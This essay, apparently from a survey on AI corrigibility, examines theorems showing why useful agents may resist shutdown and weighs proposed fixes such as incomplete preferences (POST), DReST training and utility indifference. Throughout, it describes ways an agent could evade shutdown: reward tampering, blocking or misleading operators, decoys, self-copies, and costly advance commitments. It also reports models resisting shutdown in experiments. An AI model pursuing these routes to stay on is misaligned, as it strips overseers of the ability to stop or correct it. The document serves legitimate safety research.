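There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Suppose the agent has no preference between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one. It must then prefer 4 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short one, and 3 in a short trajectory to 2 in a long one. So for each short trajectory, the agent can lack a preference between it and at most one long trajectory. It therefore lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in at least 30.

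Finer distinctions make ties even rarer. If the agent could find from 0 to 99 facts at each length, at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs could be ties. Thornley accepts that a useful agent need not have such a neat pattern of preferences. But an agent with many preferences between trajectories of the same length will also have many between trajectories of different lengths, and by the First Theorem these can lead it to interfere. The counts do not show how often this would happen in practice, because they cover all possible pairs rather than the choices the agent will actually face.

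### The Third Theorem: patient agents will pay to interfere

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and energy that an agent could spend on its work. The First Theorem leaves out these costs, but the Third Theorem suggests that they often won't be enough to deter the agent from interfering.

Thornley represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step with a number, such as the number of facts it finds. He again assumes completeness, transitivity and Option Set Independence, and he adds Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same numbers at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in both.

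A useful agent also has to be fairly patient. Suppose it would rather find no facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none at the next step. Suppose also that it does not mind whether it shuts down straight after finding the 50 facts or has one more step in which it finds nothing. Then:

- It prefers finding 0 facts, then 101, and then shutting down to finding 50, then 0, and then shutting down.
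- It is indifferent between finding 50 facts, then 0, and then shutting down, and finding 50 and shutting down immediately afterwards.
- By transitivity, it prefers finding 0 facts, then 101, and then shutting down to finding 50 and shutting down immediately afterwards.

The agent is therefore willing to give up 50 facts now to avoid shutting down at the next step. Instead of finding those facts, it could use the same resources to prevent the button from being pressed. A perfectly patient agent, which values a fact equally whenever it finds it, would give up 100 facts now to find 101 later.

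The general proof does not assume that the agent is indifferent to an extra step in which it achieves nothing. Suppose a patient agent prefers finding 4 facts and then 8 to finding 5 and then 5, and prefers 5 and then 5 to finding 6 and then 2. We can compare the middle option with finding 5 facts and then shutting down. By completeness, there are three possibilities:

- The agent prefers 5 and then 5. By transitivity, it also prefers 4 and then 8 to shutting down after finding 5, so it will give up a fact now to avoid shutdown.
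- The agent prefers shutting down after finding 5. By transitivity, it also prefers this to 6 and then 2, so it will give up a fact now to bring about shutdown.
- The agent is indifferent. Both of these conclusions then follow.

An agent with even a little patience is thus willing to sacrifice something to influence the button, and a more patient agent is willing to sacrifice more. The theorem is only about which trajectories the agent prefers. Thornley presents it as a reason to expect that the agent will use resources to influence the button, not as a proof that it will.

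### One reward for everything

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a different kind of impossibility result, about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. The agent receives one number at each step, which has to reflect both its work and its safety, and later rewards count for less. Nayebi considers a class of decision problems with three special elements:

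- OFF is an action that shuts the agent down permanently, with a reward of zero from then on.
- REWIRE is an action that tampers with the reward, so that the agent receives a fixed amount from then on. This amount is more than twice the largest genuine reward.
- Catastrophic states are ones that people consider bad but that the reward function mistakenly gives a positive reward.

Nayebi's proposition is that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements on Soares and colleagues' list across this whole class. Suppose the largest genuine reward is 1, tampering gives a reward of 3, and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Honest work then yields at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while tampering at every step yields 30 and shutting down yields 0. The agent will therefore tamper with its reward and neglect its work, and it will not choose to shut down if it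 can expect a positive reward from continuing. Nayebi adds that if an agent can reach a valuable resource only by passing through a catastrophic state, its best plan may be to cause the catastrophe.

This result depends heavily on how Nayebi sets up the problem. Shutting down always earns zero, so the designer can't balance its reward against the value of continuing, as we did by setting *s* to 10. OFF is also one of the agent's own actions, so the calculation shows that the agent won't switch itself off, not that it would stop a person from doing so. The proposition is a good reason not to rely on a single reward, but it does not show that corrigible agents are impossible. Nayebi uses it to motivate several separate rewards in a strict order of priority.

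### Which condition could we do without?

Thornley wants his theorems to guide the search for a solution. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he therefore asks whether we could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help to keep the agent shutdownable, meaning that it shuts down when people want it to.

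| Condition | Theorems | Could a useful agent violate it? | Would that keep it shutdownable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backward Induction | First | Hard to see how, because the agent would not think even one step ahead | Not discussed |
| Better Chances | First | Hard to see how, because sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it | Not discussed |
| Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
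| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Perhaps, by training an aversion to interference | Not reliably |
| Transitivity | All three | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Option Set Independence | All three | Perhaps | Some promise, but the known proposal has problems |
| Completeness | Second and Third | Under investigation | Under investigation |
| Patience | Third | Only by becoming less useful | Only if interference always costs more than the agent will pay |

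Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes, although he described this as only a cursory look.

The most natural condition to relax is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because we could try to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley sees two problems with this. The aversion might not be general enough. If we punish an agent whenever it blocks someone's way to the button, it may learn to avoid blocking people without learning to avoid misleading them. The aversion might also be too weak, because an agent that behaved well in training might later find an opportunity attractive enough to outweigh it. Developers do not understand AI systems well enough to rule out either problem.

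Thornley's questions cover only part of what we asked about the responses to Arrow. His question about shutdownability is similar to our question of whether a relaxation removes the difficulty, and his question about usefulness covers one important part of what we lose by relaxing a condition. Neither covers whether we have a separate reason to doubt that condition. A proposal could therefore pass both and still be ad hoc, which would give us less reason to trust it in untested situations.

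### The resemblance to Arrow's theorem

Like Arrow, Thornley starts from conditions that each seem mild and derives a result that nobody wants. Arrow's proof ends with a dictator and Thornley's theorems end with interference only because they assume all the other conditions. We could instead start with a useful agent that has no reason to interfere and conclude that it must violate one of the other conditions. Neither Arrow's theorem nor Thornley's theorems show which condition to give up.

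The theorems also share completeness and transitivity. Option Set Independence can look like Arrow's IIA, but it is closer to menu independence.

Violating a condition of Arrow's theorem or of a shutdown theorem is not enough to avoid the unwanted outcome. Without weak Pareto, Arrow's other conditions still lead to a dictator or an inverse dictator. An agent could have intransitive preferences about something unrelated to its shutdown button and still resist shutdown.

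But the shutdown theorems rely on a premise less precise than Arrow's five conditions, which are all exact. An agent that is indifferent between all possible outcomes satisfies every condition in the table except patience and has no reason to touch its button, but it is useless. The impossibility therefore depends on requiring the agent to be useful, which nobody has defined exactly. Thornley argues plausibly that a useful agent must discriminate between many outcomes and be fairly patient, but this is a judgement about which agents we would want, and someone could accept his proofs and still dispute it.

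Both kinds of theorem can also make people too pessimistic. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to govern AI agents, argues that regulators should limit in advance what an agent can do, and use external controls that work without its cooperation, where the corrigibility results show that we can't guarantee a stop from inside the agent. These precautions make sense whether or not Thornley's conditions hold. But his theorems do not show that every possible agent will resist shutdown. To conclude that, we would have to insist on all of his conditions, as Riker insisted on Arrow's when he argued that democracy is incoherent.

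### Procedures for people and preferences for agents

Arrow's conditions are standards for a procedure that combines the preferences of many people. Some of these conditions, such as non-dictatorship, protect those people from unfair treatment. Thornley's conditions describe the preferences of one agent that someone is going to build. He calls this work constructive decision theory because its aim is to decide how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. Even if rationality requires people to have complete preferences, a designer could have good reasons to build an agent with incomplete preferences.

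A developer also has more freedom than a town choosing a voting method. The town has to accept its residents' preferences as they are, so Black's theorem helps only if those preferences happen to be single-peaked. A developer can try to train an agent whose preferences avoid the difficulty.

However, it is harder to check whether an AI agent violates an axiom than whether a voting rule does. If a town adopts the Borda count, we can tell from the rule itself that it violates IIA. Developers create the most capable AI systems through vast automated trial and error, and even they have little idea what goes on inside them. If they tried to build an agent that violates completeness, they would have to judge from its behaviour whether they had succeeded.

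A capable agent may also seek out the cases that a relaxation fails to cover. By contrast, voters do not generally form their opinions in order to create a cycle, although individual voters may lie and a chairman may exploit a cycle. If cycles have been rare in past elections, we can therefore expect them to remain rare unless voters' opinions change a great deal.

We can't reason this way about an agent that wants to stay on. If its developers trained it not to block the button, it might build a decoy, get other agents to block the button, or create versions of itself that don't respond to the button. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would make significant sacrifices to find such methods. Even if it didn't interfere in a thousand tests, it might later, when it had more options or had found a method the tests didn't cover.

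This danger depends on which condition we relax. An agent has a reason to look for new ways to interfere only if it has a preference about what happens to the button. Training it to avoid particular methods, or penalizing interference, leaves that preference in place. If relaxing a condition removed the preference, the agent would no longer have that reason to look.

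## Is it principled to let an AI agent have incomplete preferences?

Thornley proposes giving up completeness so that the agent has no preference about when it shuts down. The agent would still prefer doing its work well to doing it badly, but no improvement in its prospects would make it prefer one shutdown time to another.

### Ties and gaps

We can tell indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. Thornley gives the example of two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills. You are indifferent between them, so if someone adds a dollar to one, you will want that one. Now suppose you can't decide between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. An extra dollar of salary for the accountant would probably not settle the matter, because you have a preferential gap between the careers.

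Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and it has no preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

In the Second Theorem's fact-finding example, completeness ruled out gaps in the agent's preferences, so the agent had a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs that match a short trajectory with a long one. If gaps are allowed, the agent can lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer whenever two trajectories are the same length.

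Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It requires much larger gaps than the one between the careers. You would probably become a clown for a salary of ten million dollars, but under POST no number of extra facts can make the agent prefer a long trajectory to a short one.

### When the agent does not know how long it will run

An agent that chooses at random between short and long trajectories might sometimes block its shutdown button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) replies that a capable agent in the real world never faces this choice. Whatever action it considers, it should assign some probability to every possible shutdown time, so it always chooses between lotteries over the same set of trajectory lengths. POST does not determine how the agent chooses between these lotteries, so Thornley adds principles that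 do.

An agent with no preference between some prizes won't give anything up to change the odds of getting them. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you would not bribe the owner to make pistachio more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between shutdown times should not give anything up to make one of them more likely.

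Thornley derives a condition called Neutrality from this principle and POST, with some other assumptions. Suppose two lotteries cover the same trajectory lengths. If one is at least as good as the other for every length, and better for some length, the agent chooses it, however likely each length is.

For example, suppose an agent is writing a speech that someone will score out of 10. It can spend some of its time making an early shutdown less likely, but this lowers the quality of the speech.

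| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will change the odds, but a neutral agent will leave them alone, because it then scores 4 instead of 3 in one outcome and 9 instead of 8 in the other.

Neutrality can't compare options when one is better for early shutdown and the other for late shutdown. Suppose an agent can earn a dollar now, or earn nothing now and three dollars later if it is still running. To be useful, it needs some way to make such investments. Thornley therefore proves a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y if

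Σ *u*(X | *l*) > Σ *u*(Y | *l*),

where *u*(X | *l*) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length *l*, and the sums run over all the possible lengths. Investing gives 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The formula contains no probabilities of different lengths, so the agent acts as if it could not affect them. Designers can still make some lengths count for more than others by choosing the scale of utility for each.

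Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals, so a neutral agent will nearly always allow shutdown. The agent might still interfere by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Several separate ways to shut the agent down would help prevent this.

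### Rewarding variety

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) to train agents to satisfy POST. The agent repeats a task many times and earns less if it keeps choosing the same trajectory length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate between lengths.

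In their experiments, agents collect coins on a grid. In run number *i*, the reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier runs of this length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the greatest total value of coins the agent could collect at this length. Dividing by *m* means that, before the discount, a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long run.

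Suppose there are two runs and two possible lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects all the coins it can. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it has the same length as the first, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, if it has the other length. If the agent chooses the short length with probability *p* in each run, the two runs differ in length with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. The agent therefore does best by choosing each length with probability one half and collecting as many coins as it can.

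Two scores measure how well an agent has learned this:

- Neutrality score = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)
- Usefulness score = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*) / max E(*C* | *L* = *l*)

*L* is the trajectory length, *C* is the value of the coins collected (with later coins counting slightly less), and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. With two lengths, the Neutrality score runs from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses each half the time. A split of 79 to 21 already scores about 0.74. The Usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

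### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments used very simple agents that each learned a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins:

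| Training | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The higher Usefulness scores surprised Cullen and colleagues. The agents with the ordinary reward did better than the DReST agents on the training grids but worse on the new ones. Choosing at random may have stopped the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

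A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training used 2,048 written tasks, each with a better and a worse option for both a short and a long trajectory. One test used 500 similar questions about kinds of task not in the training set. Another used 500 questions like the one about the speech, where interfering with shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length. The models had not trained on questions involving probabilities.

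| Model | Neutrality score | Usefulness score | Average probability of interfering | Questions where interfering was the likelier choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen before DReST | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 0.709 | 0.944 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

Training lowered Qwen's probability of interfering from above 0.5 to well below it, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. Making the models choose at random would have moved both probabilities towards 0.5, so the training did more than that. We would expect these falls if training for POST also encourages Neutrality.

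But Neutrality requires the agent never to interfere on these questions. If Qwen sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would interfere in about three cases out of ten.

Control questions also suggest that the two models learned different things. A neutral agent should interfere when doing so improves the score for every length. Qwen favoured interfering in these cases, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone", which is safe but is not the condition Thornley derived from POST.

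An earlier experiment tested a smaller Llama model on 100 questions. DReST reduced how often the model chose to influence a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent. In all these tests, the language models only picked an answer from a list and did not have to discover a way to interfere.

### Doubts about completeness that are older than the theorem

Economists and philosophers questioned completeness long before anyone proved theorems about shutdown. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness, because he doubted both that real people have complete preferences and that rationality requires them. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang discussed choices, such as between two careers, where neither option is better and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better than the other. Thornley gives the everyday example of someone with no preference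 between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, who nevertheless prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

These arguments show that gaps are possible and often reasonable, but they don't fully support POST. The gaps they describe would close if one option improved enough, and arise because the options are good in different ways, as a clown's life and an accountant's are. It isn't hard to compare finding 3 facts by Tuesday with finding 300 by Friday, and most employers would prefer the 300.

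The designer's aims have to justify the particular preference gaps in POST. If people should decide when an agent stops, the agent doesn't need a preference about when it stops, even if it could achieve much more by continuing. This argument doesn't depend on the Second Theorem.

### The money pump

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to make itself worse off. Suppose the agent is going to have a long trajectory in which it finds 4 facts:

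1. Someone offers to exchange this for a short trajectory with 3 facts. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers to exchange the short trajectory for a long one with 3 facts. The agent has no preference here either, so it may accept again.
3. The agent now has a long trajectory with 3 facts, although it could have kept a long one with 4, which it prefers.

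Decision theorists call this a money pump, because a trader could repeat the process and profit each time. It can't happen to an agent with complete and transitive preferences. If such an agent were indifferent between the first two trajectories, it would prefer the short one to the long one with 3 facts and would refuse the second exchange.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse by the agent's own standards than another available plan. This would matter for safety as well as performance, because a capable agent that noticed the problem might complete its preferences in response, and would then have preferences about shutdown again.

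Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. For instance, it could refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the long trajectory with 4 facts, it would refuse the long one with 3. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that rational preferences between two options should not depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and clearly it can. But this means that avoiding the money pump also requires relaxing the condition that choices depend only on what the agent can still get.

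*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops such a rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent chooses any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. The agent never has to choose an option over one it prefers, because the rule only narrows the choice between options when the agent has no preference between them.

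The rule might still remove the gaps in the agent's preferences in practice. After the first exchange, the agent always refuses the long trajectory with 3 facts, just as if it preferred the short one. After enough decisions like this, it might behave like an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen compares this to a mule that can't choose between hay and water and sets off towards the hay. We can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily. Petersen also proves a limit on how many gaps can disappear as an agent comes across options it had not foreseen, at least if chance plays no part. If we sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class, at least one option from each class is always open to arbitrary choice. Under POST, each trajectory length can be such a class.

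In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that this does not help with shutdown. An agent might choose arbitrarily at the start between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does. If it chose the second and stuck to it, it might stop its operators from pressing the button.

This is a good objection to relying on POST and a planning rule alone. Neutrality partly answers it. Real plans leave some chance of shutdown at every time, and blocking the operators uses resources, so a neutral agent would prefer the same plan without the blocking.

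But Neutrality can fail when the agent makes commitments before it receives some news, as in a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues. Suppose an agent will earn 2 dollars, and a coin toss decides whether it could earn 3 more by running longer. If the toss goes badly, the agent will run longer anyway but earn nothing more. If the toss goes well, there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent will shut down before it can earn the extra money. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that reduces this chance to 20 per cent.

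If the agent shuts down early, it has $2 whether or not it built the robot. If it shuts down late, it has $2.50 on average without the robot and $3.33 with it, because with the robot more of the late shutdowns follow good news. So a neutral agent will build the robot if building it is free. Under Neutrality+, with the same scale for both lengths, it will build the robot if doing so costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects such commitments to require a lot of resources in practice, and those that require few to be easy to notice, because a neutral agent won't spend resources to hide them.

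### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform badly. Suppose an agent in a grid can collect 1 coin in the normal time, or 100 if it presses a button that gives it more time. A perfectly neutral agent in the DReST experiments presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Both have a Usefulness score of 1, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. If the button let the agent collect a million coins instead of 100, the neutral agent would still press it only half the time, so there is no limit to how many coins it can miss out on.

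Thorstad compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you would rather have kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely.

Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that the number of coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness. They did not use it because an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer trajectories, and so might resist shutdown. They defend neutral agents with Thornley's argument about uncertainty. Outside the training grids, a neutral agent behaves like a person who still saves, plans and works despite being certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment. It does not choose at random how long to run.

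This answers part of the objection. If people decide how long the agent runs, they can leave it on whenever they want the 100 coins. But Thornley gives another example in which the loss remains. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent, and if the agent keeps running, it will earn another 100 dollars. The expected balance is 100 dollars if it works honestly and 3 dollars if it steals. A neutral agent steals, because stealing adds one dollar more to the balance whether the agent shuts down early or late.

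The threat of shutdown therefore does not deter a neutral agent. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, repeating this until it behaves well. That is a reasonable answer for small thefts, but not for irreversible harms, which retraining can't undo.

Thorstad also doubts that resistance to shutdown is likely enough to justify this kind of sacrifice. The case for POST is strongest for agents that could do a lot of damage by resisting shutdown but little before people notice a problem and switch them off.

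### A committee that disagrees about shutdown

We can describe an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a utility function and a veto. The agent prefers one option to another only if all the members do. Wentworth has described agents this way. Petersen uses a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley that represents a broad class of such agents with sets of probability and utility functions. Weymark's oligarchies have the same form, since an oligarchy leaves two options unranked when its members disagree about them.

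Two members are enough for POST. One always prefers longer trajectories and the other always prefers shorter ones, but they agree on which of two same-length trajectories is better. They therefore have a joint preference between same-length trajectories that differ in quality, and they block each other when the lengths differ.

An oligarchy is unfair to the people outside it, and its vetoes can prevent a group from making decisions it needs to make. Neither objection applies in the same way to an AI agent with incomplete preferences. The committee members are only parts of a description of the agent, so nobody is left out, and the designer wants them to disagree about when to shut down.

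However, this deadlock is useful only when the agent knows how long each trajectory will be. In the speech example, suppose one member adds 100 points for a late shutdown and the other adds 100 for an early one. Each calculates expected utility in the usual way:

| | Member who prefers late shutdown | Member who prefers early shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the odds alone | 46 | 66 |
| Change the odds | 76.5 | 36.5 |

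The committee's members disagree, so the agent has no preference. If it then chooses at random, it will sometimes interfere with shutdown. Neutrality requires it not to change the odds of shutdown, which means overruling the member who prefers late shutdown. Thornley's agent is therefore more than a committee with vetoes. Under Neutrality+, it can rank all lotteries that cover the same lengths, so in practice it will hardly ever lack a preference. Designers would train the agent to have no preference between some trajectories so that it later ignores the odds of shutdown.

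The principle against paying to change the odds is therefore essential, but it is less obviously right when the gaps in preference are large than when the choice is between ice creams. If you can't choose between two careers, you might reasonably pay something to make one of them more likely, because part of you badly wants it. Designers can't assume that every competent agent will follow the principle, and may have to train an agent to do so.

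Bargaining of the kind Buchanan and Tullock described could also break the deadlock. Wentworth and Lorell argued that the members of an agent's committee could all expect to gain by agreeing in advance how to settle their disagreements. Such an agreement would benefit a town, but an agent whose committee settled its disagreements about shutdown would have complete preferences again.

### How completeness does on the five tests

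| Test | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate reason | Good | The doubts about completeness are older than the shutdown theorems, and people have their own reasons to want control over when an agent stops |
| Removes difficulty | Fair | The agent has no preference between shutdown times, but it may still interfere through commitments made in advance |
| Holds in use | Fair | Training worked on new tasks, but only with small models that chose from a list |
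| Price stated | Good | Thornley describes the thefts and the advance commitments himself |
| Unplanned results | Fair | DReST agents did better on new grids, although other ways of adding randomness might have the same effect |

Giving up completeness is therefore a principled relaxation. Allowing intransitive ties in a group ranking also had a good separate reason, but it only replaced one difficulty with another. Giving up completeness does better, because a neutral agent has a reason to control its own shutdown in far fewer cases than an agent with complete preferences.

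We know much less about whether the relaxation will succeed. POST has a practical advantage over training an agent to dislike interference, because developers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts but may not recognise every form of manipulation. Cullen and colleagues hypothesise that this will make POST easier to instil reliably, and plan to test it against other conditions. They also plan to try DReST on agents that operate computers and browse the web, which would have more opportunity to find their own ways of delaying shutdown.

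## Are the other ways round the shutdown theorems principled?

Researchers have also proposed agents that accept shutdown while keeping complete preferences, and each proposal resembles a response to Arrow's theorem. The proposals are to adjust the value of shutdown to match that of the agent's other options, require good behaviour in fewer situations, have the agent learn from shutdown requests, or rank safety above the agent's work.

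### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. This doesn't make the AI safe, because it can try to take control of the detonator or the person holding it. It would have no reason to do so if it didn't care whether the detonator went off.

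The method uses one utility function for the agent's work, *U*ₙ, and another for shutting down, *U*ₛ. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent receives *U*ₙ. If someone does, it receives *U*ₛ plus a correcting term:

*f* = E(*U*ₙ | no press) − E(*U*ₛ | press).

Adding *f* makes the expected utility after a press equal to the expected utility without one, so the agent gains nothing by changing the odds of a press. Both expectations depend on what the agent has done so far.

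Recall the agent whose work was worth 10, or 9 if it spent effort on influencing the button. Suppose shutting down is worth 5 before the correction:

| Action | Chance of a press | Work if no press | Correction | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a press less likely | 10% | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Make a press more likely | 90% | 9 | 4 | 9 |

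The agent leaves the button alone regardless of what shutdown was worth before the correction, so the programmers no longer have to find the right reward for shutdown. If the agent wins a lottery, the correction increases to match.

Thornley points out that such an agent violates Option Set Independence. Suppose it can either shut down or do a job worth 10, and the correction makes these equally good. If a job worth 15 becomes available, the correction rises and the agent prefers shutting down to the job worth 10, although neither option has changed. One of the rules that avoids Arrow's theorem similarly depends on which options are available, because it rescales each person's utilities to the best and worst of them.

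But critics of IIA had a reason to consider a third option, because it could show whether one person envied another or how strongly a voter preferred one candidate to another. The job worth 15 gives no information about how good it is to shut down, and it affects the ranking only because the designer wants to cancel an incentive.

### What indifference leaves out

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should also want to preserve the switch, but the correcting term doesn't achieve this. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that the agent chooses its early actions as if no shutdown instruction could ever come. It would sell the wiring that connects the button to its power supply for a gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues found that the agent may also fail to make sure it receives the right instruction, and may build other agents that ignore the button.

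A simpler version of the correction is even more fragile. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), an agent that reaches a place where people can shut it down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. The agent goes there and accepts shutdown if avoiding the place would slightly reduce its reward, but it stays away if it can gain slightly more by doing so, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else. Making the agent exactly indifferent between the two routes would leave its choice undetermined. People could break such ties, but the agent would then have to consult them whenever an action might affect its chance of shutdown, which would leave it little autonomy.

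In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed an improvement called causal indifference. The agent maximises

E(*U*ₙ | do(no request)) + E(*U*ₛ | do(request)),

where "do" means that the agent imagines someone setting the instruction from outside, so that its own actions could not have influenced it. It therefore prepares for both cases, which gives it a reason to keep the wiring and build obedient machines. But Carey and Everitt note that it still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to ask for shutdown.

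### Indifferent agents make bad bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, shows that indifference has a more general cost. It concerns an event, such as a button press, that an agent should not try to influence, and two conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
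- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely.

Suppose Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can bet on the winner by sending a courier to either country. The courier argues so well for peace that whichever country he visits will probably surrender and has only a 10 per cent chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

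| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer betting on Southland. By weak indifference, it prefers to place that bet through Southland, because this saves the courier's fee whoever wins. But if the courier is going to Southland, sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer betting on Northland, and by weak indifference it prefers to place that bet through Northland. This is the first row again, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

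We can construct a similar case for any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes equally, so an agent with acyclic preferences must violate one of the conditions in some cases. An agent with utility indifference violates sane pure bets. If it values paperclips, it will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. It will accept even if a press is almost certain, because the correcting term makes up for the loss.

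The result also applies to Thornley's neutral agents, because Neutrality implies weak indifference. Under Neutrality+, with the same scale for both lengths, an agent would accept a bet that pays 2 dollars if it shuts down late and costs 1 dollar if it shuts down early, even if an early shutdown is 99 per cent likely. This is a drawback of both Armstrong's correction and giving up completeness in the way Thornley suggests.

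A comment on the proof gives a separate reason to doubt sane pure bets. Suppose an AI is meant to increase human intelligence. It could conduct careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that increases intelligence sooner but also makes people love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, so sane pure bets requires the AI to release the virus. This is a good objection to the condition, but it isn't a reason to adopt Armstrong's correction instead, because an agent with that correction would release the virus too.

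### Asking for good behaviour in fewer situations

We could require less of the agent instead of changing its preferences. Thorstad requires it to accept shutdown requests only when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He also drops the requirement that it never encourage shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps ask people to switch it off.

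Thorstad does not explain how to build such an agent, but he argues that existing theorems and experiments don't show that it would be difficult. In the experiment with maths problems, for example, resisting shutdown did no serious harm. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to shut themselves down.

A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar suggests that unfamiliar situations are more dangerous. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave perfectly in training. If one such function favours shutting down in a new situation, we can swap its reward for being shut down with its reward for some other new state that the agent can keep returning to. The swapped function fits the training just as well, but a sufficiently patient agent that learned it would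 not shut down. If there are many such states, most of the functions the agent might have learned favour staying on.

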